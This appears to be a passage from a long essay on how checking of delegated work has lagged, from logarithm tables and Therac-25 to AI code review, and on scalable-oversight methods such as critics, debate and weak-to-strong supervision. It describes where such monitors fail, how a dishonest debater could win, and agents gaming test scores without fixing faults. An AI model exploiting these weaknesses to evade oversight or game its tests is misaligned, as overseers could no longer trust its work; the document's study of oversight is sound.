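These explanations concern what people found possible or convenient to delegate. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum asked which tasks they ought to delegate. Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks into questions, and he was dismayed that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated treatment. He argued that it is immoral to use computers for what Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, described as "tasks that ought to be done only by humans".

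Weizenbaum argued that a judge or a therapist understands other people through having lived a human life, with a body, a childhood and relationships. A computer has had no such life, however capable it becomes. It might reach the same decision as a good judge, but in his view it would do so on grounds that no person should have to accept. According to RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, a review of the book, he also thought that nobody should do certain kinds of research.

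John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, replied in a hostile review that using a program as a psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science could produce such a program. Buchanan, who helped develop MYCIN, was milder and thought the book could help readers sharpen their moral criteria.

McCarthy's answer works if both sides can agree on what counts as a cure and observe it. A prison sentence has no such outcome, and people can agree on all the figures and still disagree about what a correct score is, as they did over COMPAS. But Weizenbaum's argument is also incomplete, because he assumes that the person being judged cares more about who understands them than about the result. A defendant facing a prejudiced judge might well prefer the program.

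European law takes a position between the two. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. Britain loosened its own version with a 2025 act, which lets organisations automate most decisions if they tell the person and offer a way to contest the result before a human, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Both laws mostly guarantee that people can ask for a human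 to review a decision, and neither reserves lending or any other task for humans.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI executives have now argued publicly about handing over much more. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some employees at Anthropic, which makes Claude, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical. Supporters compare this to letting cars drive themselves once statistics show that they are safer.

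Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. She noted that he had also predicted many cases where people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

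Anthropic's rivals argued against a handover, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

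Amodei answered the Axios report on the day it appeared. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that he wrote that he did not believe people should surrender free will to AI and called the suggestion that he did "absurd". He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination, just as it would not justify autocracy. He accused Axios of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favoured letting AI complete tasks in many cases, but thought it might make sense to slow some uses that threaten jobs or that let AI develop more powerful AI without enough supervision. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported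 that he also said his rivals repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

An Axios spokesperson stood by its report, telling Newsweek that it "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argued that it was still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders had been more explicit.

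Some observers doubt that the companies differ much. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI described a "silent consensus" across the industry that AI will take control of institutions. He said that people share this view because they think the takeover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

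Amodei and his rivals all say that people should govern and that AI may do a great deal of work, but governing and work are hard to tell apart. Designing a cancer drug is clearly a task, and doctors can test the drug before anyone relies on it. Robodebt also completed a task from beginning to end, but that task was an act of government for the Australians who received its demands.

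## Why checking fell behind, and where it kept up

Robodebt ran for four years without an adequate check, while comparers at the *Nautical Almanac* caught errors from the first edition onward. The table gives the dates for all eight cases. Printed tables and predictive formulas have two rows each because checking went differently for different parts of them. The table omits MYCIN because doctors never relied on it.

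| Task | General reliance | Check in use at the time | Adequate check | How errors came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithms | 1630s | Comparison with other tables, mostly copies | Late 1820s at the earliest | Babbage found several tables wrong in the same places |
| Lunar distances | 1767 | Two human computers and a comparer | 1767 | Irregular differences |
| Moon positions from punched cards | Mid-1930s | Differencing | Mid-1930s | Irregular differences |
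| Parole prediction in Illinois | Mid-1930s | Results for the men whose records set the points | Early 1950s | Later parolees violated parole less often than predicted |
| Credit scores | Late 1970s | Validation on accepted borrowers | Late 1970s for those borrowers, never for refused applicants | Defaults |
| Computer proofs | About 1977 | Separate programs, and readers for the rest | 2004 for the four-colour theorem, still spreading in 2026 for others | A student read the part done by hand |
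| Layouts of computer parts (XCON) | 1980 | An expert looked at every layout | 1980 | Problem reports from supervisors |
| Radiotherapy control (Therac-25) | 1983 | Checks inside the same software | 1987–1989 | Injured patients |
| Second look at mammograms | 2002–2008 | The manufacturer's studies | 2015 | Researchers compared clinics' readings with cancer registries |
| Branch accounts as evidence (Horizon) | 2000 | A legal presumption that computers work | 2019 | A lawsuit opened the supplier's error log |

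The lags run from nothing to two centuries. Six explanations fit some of these cases, but every one of them fails somewhere.

### Checks that cost as much as the work

Recalculating a logarithm takes about as much labour as calculating it the first time, which largely explains why compilers reprinted Vlacq for so long. The twenty work-years that Flyspeck needed also suggest that checking lagged because it was laborious, as do two cases where it became easier. One man with a desk calculator corrected Shanks's π, and AI cut the wait for a formal proof from years to about a day.

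Checking was likely to lag when it took a lot of work, but people also left easy checks undone. Anyone could have found some of Vlacq's errors by comparing two pages and adding 1, and Horizon could have rejected a barcode it had already accepted. People sometimes paid for laborious checks from the start, as Maskelyne did for the almanac.

### Checks that shared the errors

Compilers who compared one copy of Vlacq's tables with another believed they had checked their tables. Shared errors lengthen the lag in checking because people who think they already have a check see no reason to look for a better one. Baily's star and the programs that failed together show that the same thing can happen without copying.

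This explains how an error survives checking, but not why nobody checked, which was the problem in several of the worst cases. The branch that sent the cash to Dalmellington had its own record of how much was in the pouch, and cancer registries did not rely on the software that marked mammograms. Good independent evidence existed in both cases, but for years nobody used it systematically.

### Answers that came late, or for only some people

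The wait for an outcome is about a year for a mammogram and five years for parole, much shorter than the lag in checking in either field. Lenders had to wait for outcomes too, yet the law called for them to validate their scores at about the time they came to rely on them. Waiting also doesn't explain the lag for logarithms, because anyone willing to do the sums could always have checked the answers.

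A lack of outcomes to check against explains the lag much better when the outcomes never arrive than when they are only delayed. Lenders still don't know how many of the people they refused would have repaid, and they can't find out by waiting.

### Who paid for the mistakes

Clinics collected the same fee whether or not the software helped their patients. The Post Office stood to recover money from the people it accused. But a wrong layout from XCON would have wasted parts and time in Digital's own factory, and Digital had an editor look at every layout from the first month. Of the six explanations, this one fits the most rows of the table.

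Whether people checked results did not always depend on whether they would suffer from an error. A bad lunar distance would have endangered sailors rather than Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, but he checked anyway. A wrong proof would have embarrassed Appel and Haken, yet the formal check came 27 years later. AECL faced lawsuits over the Therac-25, so it bore at least part of the cost of its errors, but it kept insisting that overdoses were impossible.

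### Past success and attention

Success may have made people careless with the Therac-25. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients on its machine before the first accident there, and AECL had reused code from a machine with a good record. Horizon counts against this as a general explanation, because subpostmasters kept reporting shortfalls they could not explain. Mammogram software is a weaker counterexample. Nearly all its marks were false alarms, but a radiologist might still have found the absence of a mark reassuring.

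The general argument is much older than today's AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered factories and aircraft where engineers had automated the routine work and left a person to watch for trouble. Vigilance studies had shown that when little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching it for more than about half an hour. The system therefore needs an alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator can judge only whether those decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". The paper reasons from earlier studies and reports no new experiment.

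*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes experiments on the problem. In one, 80 students flew simulated flights, following a target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and the map never did. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

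Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also obeyed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 and the others to 83.7. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) says in its summary that people without the aid did better, which is true of the unannounced events but not of the whole session. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If the aid had failed more than about twice as often, they would probably have done better without it.

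Skitka then compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students who worked alone. Neither a second person nor a prompt to verify each instruction made a measurable difference. Explaining automation bias to the students beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

These were students earning course credit, and missing a gauge put nobody's life at risk, which may matter a great deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not tested specialists on their own kind of work, while five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The three studies that found bias among specialists doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of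 it. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work.

None of this directly tests whether success gradually reduces people's attention, but an experiment with programmers comes closer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible test, and in two it passed the test but contained a hidden defect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions.

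Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't, so time was a better guide than confidence to whether they had fixed it. If a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, they fixed 12 out of 24. If one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 out of 11. A single success seems to have been enough to cancel the effect of the failure. In an interview before the experiment, one person had said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." But the 1 out of 11 figure comes from just six people, and over the whole experiment a visible failure made no difference to later detection.

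Better displays may not make checking more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that spelled out an agent's assumptions. People using it found the agent's errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge also argued that people lose skills they don't use. An operator who has spent years only watching a plant is out of practice by the time the automation fails, which is when the job calls for more than ordinary skill. The first supervisors of an automated plant may cope because they used to run it by hand, but their successors will never have done so.

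The eight cases offer almost no evidence that checking lagged because people had lost the skill to do it. Sang could still recalculate logarithms in 1874, and the Tyler physicist could still investigate his machine. Robodebt did remove most of the staff work that used to catch mismatches, but the government chose to remove it while people still knew how to do it.

The best-known modern evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to point out growths in late 2021. The AI was on for some days and off for others. The study compared only examinations done without it, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after.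 The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study compared two periods and was not randomised. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the two groups may have differed in ways that were not measured. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, which can strongly affect how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

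Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. They had about 28 years' experience on average, and three months is a short time in which to forget how to find an adenoma. They could have got used to the AI's help and looked less carefully on days without it.

A Norwegian trial fits that reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after they stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

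The trial does not rule out a modest lasting loss. For the six experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval overlaps with the one from the Polish study, which estimated 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The two studies also counted different things, since the Norwegian doctors judged polyp size by eye. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites as reassuring a third study, in which detection without AI did not fall over three years. But doctors may improve in three years anyway, which could hide a loss.

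People who are still learning may be at more risk. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let some of them use a chatbot that had the answers, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the last three problems, against 74% of the control group. That gap is probably too big, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and the chatbot could help weak participants reach that minimum. The second experiment, with 585 people and a fairer test for exclusion, found 71% against 77%. Those who had mostly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, but they chose to use the chatbot that way, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and nobody's pay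 depended on being right, so the results are weak evidence about whether a whole profession could lose the ability to check its machines.

Other studies of learning have conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Shen and Tamkin, in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz. In a supervised trial with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked it to explain things.

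### When not checking was reasonable

So far a lag has looked like a failure, but checking has a price, and sometimes the right amount of it is none. A check pays when

error rate × loss per error × chance of catching the error > cost of the check

Babbage later traced six errors to Vlacq's table of about 100,000 logarithms. Even if there were really sixty, a surveyor using a seven-figure table around 1700 would have met one in about 1,700 look-ups, and it would typically have put a distance out by a quarter of a millimetre per kilometre. Recalculating every entry would have made no sense, and neither would checking the later digits of π, since nobody needed them.

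The publisher could have helped every later user of the book by correcting the printing plates once. A check that wasn't worth any one surveyor's time might therefore have been worthwhile for all of them together, but no single user had reason to pay for it.

The gap is wider when errors harm somebody else. Suppose a company's software sends demands for payment, and 2% of them are wrong (all the figures are invented). Having a clerk review them would cost £20 per demand and catch 80% of the wrong ones. Each wrong demand does £3,000 of damage in total, including the recipient's lost work, legal advice and distress, but the company pays only £200 to handle the complaint.

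| Whose losses count | Loss per wrong demand | Expected saving per review | Cost of a review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's only | £200 | 0.02 × 0.8 × £200 = £3.20 | £20 |
| Everybody's | £3,000 | 0.02 × 0.8 × £3,000 = £48 | £20 |

Each review would benefit society by more than twice what it costs, but the company would lose £16.80 on it. The company would check voluntarily only if each wrong demand cost it more than £1,250. If some recipients pay the wrong demands, it profits from its mistakes. Checking could lag indefinitely even though nobody in this example is careless or dishonest.

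*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a person should spend checking an AI's draft. In the model, each further minute is less likely to turn up an error, so a sensible checker stops when the chance that one remains falls below a fixed level. That level is 0.85% if an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and causes ten hours of trouble if missed. The checker should then spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, and about 4 if 2% do. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after checking. A better AI therefore saves checking time without improving the finished work, until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. The exact match between the final error rates depends on how the model assumes the chance of finding an error falls with time, but the model gives a reason why reviewers might rationally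 check less as a system improves.

It also shows the danger of cutting back on checks too soon. Lijo had an AI model review briefs drafted by another and told it that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it actually did. Compared with when it was given the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and the share of briefs in which it missed a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. The experiment tested one model following explicit costs, so it is weak evidence of how people would behave.

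The rule requires an error rate, and somebody has to check results to get one. In Lijo's example, a person would have to check about 350 drafts and find no errors before concluding with 95% confidence that checking could stop. AECL had no such evidence when it put the chance of selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. The Post Office assumed its errors were negligible while its supplier held the records that could have shown whether this was true. A lag in checking can be reasonable given what people believe about the error rate, but still unreasonable if they never tried to measure it.

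### Delegations that nobody wrote about

Histories like these over-represent failures, because historians have little reason to study a payroll program that added up correctly for thirty years. That makes long and harmful lags look more common than they are, so nobody can use these cases to estimate how often checking falls behind.

The bias also runs the other way. A delegation whose errors nobody has found looks like one that went well. Vlacq's tables would have counted as a success before the 1820s, and a lender's record looks clean partly because it omits the good customers the lender turned away. The forgotten cases must include some that deserved a great deal of attention, along with many that deserved none.

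Comparisons within one field are less exposed to the problem. Navigators used logarithms and lunar distances together, but only the lunar distances had a paid comparer. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 contained the same fault, but separate circuits on the Therac-20 stopped the beam. In each pair, one case succeeded because somebody had deliberately provided a check.

A single counterexample is also enough to show that an explanation is incomplete, however the cases were chosen. But these ten cases can't show how much each factor contributed. In the Horizon case, the accuser held or controlled the records, stood to gain from the accusations and had a legal presumption in its favour, all at once, so we can't tell what would have happened without one of these. Separating their effects would take a much larger set of cases, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as every program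 that a government department adopted in a given year.

Even then, some of the dates would be debatable, as they are for airliner software, because they depend on what counts as an adequate check.

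## What the cases suggest for overseeing AI systems

Writing software is now one of the most widely delegated mental tasks, and the companies that delegate it keep good records. A programmer submits each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. Output per developer reached double its earlier level in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

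| | Before the target | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The whole company was producing 3.1 times as many changes with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that no person had reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed changes grew to roughly nine times what it had been.

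The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. That is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that the checking is adequate, because somebody has to notice an error before reverting it. Nobody noticed the error in Shanks's calculation of π for 92 years. He et al. warn that counts of reverts and quick follow-up fixes miss many defects and don't show whether the code is getting harder to maintain.

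Reviewers elsewhere are also reading less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. These organisations reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes that did show one. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. Both rates fell, which suggests that reviewers are spreading their attention over more code, though some of the other changes may contain undetected AI code. Programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that, when working with AI, they reviewed fewer pull requests and more often lost track of what their own code was supposed to do.

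Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to measure how much of the extra code produced with AI tools becomes finished software. Adopting every generation of AI tool raised commits (recorded batches of changes) by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the increase in releases is limited by the work people still do at later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. If writing and reviewing each took half the time needed for a release, a tool that wrote code instantly could at most double the number of releases.

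Their study doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because a release also depends on someone deciding that the software is worth releasing. On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not, so people may not have wanted some of the extra software. But a company with more code than its staff can read must hold some back or let some through unread. The company that He and colleagues studied increasingly let code through unread, and late in the study it began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

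Reliance on AI-written code became general at that company around the beginning of 2026. Whether an adequate check came with it depends on how many defects the AI reviewers miss, which He and colleagues did not measure. The company could find out by having people thoroughly examine a random sample of AI-approved changes, much as a lender can test its formula by lending to a few people it would normally refuse. If they found no serious defect in 300 changes, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all AI-approved changes had one.

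### AI critics

The simplest method of scalable oversight is critique. One model produces an answer, another lists possible faults and the reasons for them, and a person decides which faults are real. Suppose a model writes a 2,000-line program, and a critic reports that it will crash if a customer's order is empty. The person can check that by running the program with an empty order, without reading all 2,000 lines.

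Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic like this for code in 2024. It caught more bugs than the reviewers OpenAI had paid to check the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

The closest historical check is the mammogram software, which also marked suspicious places and left the decision to a person. A critic has the advantage of giving reasons that a reviewer can test, while the software only put an asterisk on the X-ray. But both raise false alarms, and the share of alarms that are false grows as the work being checked improves. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones (the figures are invented). If 20 changes in 1,000 are faulty, the critic flags 16 of them along with 98 sound ones, so about one alarm in seven is real. If the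 author of the changes improves until only 5 in 1,000 are faulty, about one alarm in 26 is real. A reviewer will probably start to dismiss the alarms, as radiologists did.

A critic can also mislead people when it finds nothing. Radiologists found fewer of the cancers that the software had left unmarked. Similarly, a programmer may skim a code change that an AI reviewer has approved.

### Debate between models

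Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. It is meant for questions whose full answer is too long or too technical for the judge:

1. Two models argue for different answers to the same question.
2. Each attacks the weakest step in the other's argument, so the dispute narrows to a point that the judge can decide.
3. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks a winner.
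4. Training rewards the winner. If a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, the models should learn to argue for true ones.

In an experiment that Akbir Khan and colleagues published in 2024, the debaters could read a story but the judges could not. The judges saw the debaters' arguments, with genuine quotations from the story marked. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Part of that gain probably came from the quotations, which gave the judges information from the story.

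A trial works in a similar way. The Horizon cases show that both sides need the evidence, since the subpostmasters won only after their expert had seen Fujitsu's error log. It is easy to give two models the same evidence. But the subpostmasters and the Post Office knew different things and wanted different outcomes, while two copies of one model have the same gaps in knowledge, and neither will correct an error they share.

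A dishonest debater may also win by making a complicated argument. If one step out of hundreds is wrong, its opponent may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the bad step. Baily had this problem with the star χ Cephei when he suspected a mistake but repeated it in his recalculation. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. Their mathematical proof assumes that small errors in judging the steps don't overturn the conclusion. It isn't yet known whether arguments about real research or policy satisfy that assumption.

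### Weaker models supervising stronger ones

People may eventually have to train models that know more than they do. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI imitated this in 2023 by letting a weak model teach a strong one. The weak model labelled a set of examples, getting some wrong, and the strong model trained on those labels. The researchers then tested the strong model against the correct answers, which they had kept back. They measured success as

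(score with weak labels − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 90% after training on correct labels but 78% after training on the weak model's labels, then the weak labels recovered 18 of the 30 points between the two models, or 60% of the gap. On language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained by a GPT-2-level teacher performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, far better than its teacher. The method did much worse at training models to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer.

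The student can do better than its teacher because many of the teacher's mistakes are random. If the teacher mislabels 30% of the examples of some kind, the student can still learn the right label from the other 70%. But if the teacher gets every example of that kind wrong, the student learns the mistake. COMPAS had the same weakness, since a score fitted to arrests averages out random variation between cases but reproduces any consistent bias in whom the police arrest. Unlike COMPAS, which had only the data it was fitted to, a large language model may already have learned the right answer in earlier training and need only a rough indication of what it is being trained to do.

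A weak supervisor resembles Crommelin, who checked an office's calculations of the Moon's position against worse calculations of his own. Sadler had to trace each disagreement to its source. In weak-to-strong training, nobody traces the disagreements, and the student model has to override its teacher without help.

Some researchers hope to build a chain in which people supervise one model, that model supervises a slightly stronger one, and so on. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues used games between models to estimate how often such a chain would succeed if the final model were 400 Elo points above the first overseer. With that gap, the stronger chess player would expect to score about 10 points in 11 games. The estimated success rate was 52% in a debate game and between 9% and 14% in three others. These rates are low for a safeguard, though the games are artificial.

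### Breaking the work into parts

The remaining method divides a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it to summarise whole books. A model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People could judge each step by comparing a summary with a few pages of text, without having read the book.

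Prony organised his tables in much the same way, and dividing the work is still attractive because each piece takes less skill to check than the whole. But a task with many small steps needs very reliable checks. If a task has 100 steps and each is right 99% of the time, all 100 will be right only 37% of the time. If a checker catches and corrects nine mistakes in ten, the chance that every step is right rises to 90%. Proof assistants take this method furthest, and they could verify million-line proofs in 2026 because the kernel checks every step and almost never errs.

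Prony's mathematicians understood the whole calculation before they divided it. With AI, the model may divide the task itself, and a piece may be missing or address the wrong question. Checking the pieces helps little if the plan is wrong. In Robodebt, every division of annual income by 26 was correct, but the scheme wrongly treated the average as what a person had actually earned each fortnight.

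### Models that make the same mistakes

All these methods work better when the checker and the worker fail on different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are. Raw agreement is a bad measure, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 81% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, they have covered 9 of the 19 points between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a similarity of about 0.47. (The paper's own measure also uses how confident each model was in every option.)

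"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for how accurate the models were. When weaker models were used to train stronger ones, the stronger models gained more if the two knew different things. The paper also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. Kim and colleagues saw the same trend and report that two models are also more likely to share errors if they come from the same developer or have the same basic design.

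Models may make the same mistakes for reasons other than common training. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to right than others, so a good model that errs is more likely to pick one of the closer ones. Some questions are also harder for every model, as some inputs were for the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Whatever the cause, an AI reviewer is least likely to catch the mistakes that a similar model is most likely to make.

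A company that uses AI to review AI-written code should therefore consider which models it pairs. Using models from different suppliers helps a little, but using a different kind of evidence should help more. Running the program on real data gives a result that doesn't depend on either model's judgment, just as the circuits on the Therac-20 stopped the beam without relying on the software. Tests written by the same model that wrote the code are a weaker check, because if it misinterpreted the task, its tests may repeat the error.

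### Goals with a number and goals without one

AI agents already do very well at research when success can be measured with a number. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on reducing ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them on a small model and used the scores on public tests to decide what to try next. Their best methods reduced all ten faults and beat ideas from experienced researchers. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the results.

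An agent that sees its test scores can learn to do well on the tests without fixing the fault. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried the methods on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements carried over. Parole tables in Illinois lacked this sort of validation at first.

AI may also be overtaking experts at choosing experiments. According to analyses cited in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), AI outperforms a baseline of human experts, and its ability to direct research has doubled every three months since December 2025.

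Most decisions about what to research have no score to go by. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers provided the labels by scoring 135 AI-written proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, spending about ten minutes in total on each proposal.

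Before the discussions, researchers' preferences agreed with those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher still felt strongly confident about after a discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs where the researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the first researcher's preference on 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, and the other 18 models all scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing.

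Even the 60% is uncertain. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one scored that high. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is harder to attribute to luck. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, so it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues attribute the low score on those 18 to the models' habit of favouring the proposal that answered the shared question more directly, although they were instructed not to concentrate on that.

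Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A model can evidently be good at those tasks without having this kind of judgement.

The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models, because the labels came from researchers who had talked to each other, and the models had no such discussion. The labels also have the same weakness as MYCIN's evaluations. Nobody carried out the 135 proposals to see which ones produced useful results, so a model that judged research better than the experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

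Other tests had similar results. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models whether research proposals were sound and compared their answers with experts' judgements. With an ordinary prompt, the open model Llama 3.3 70B accepted every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a harsher prompt, it caught 55.6% of the weak proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Llama 3.3 is now an old model, but the result shows how much a model's verdict can depend on the wording of the prompt. In political science, Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

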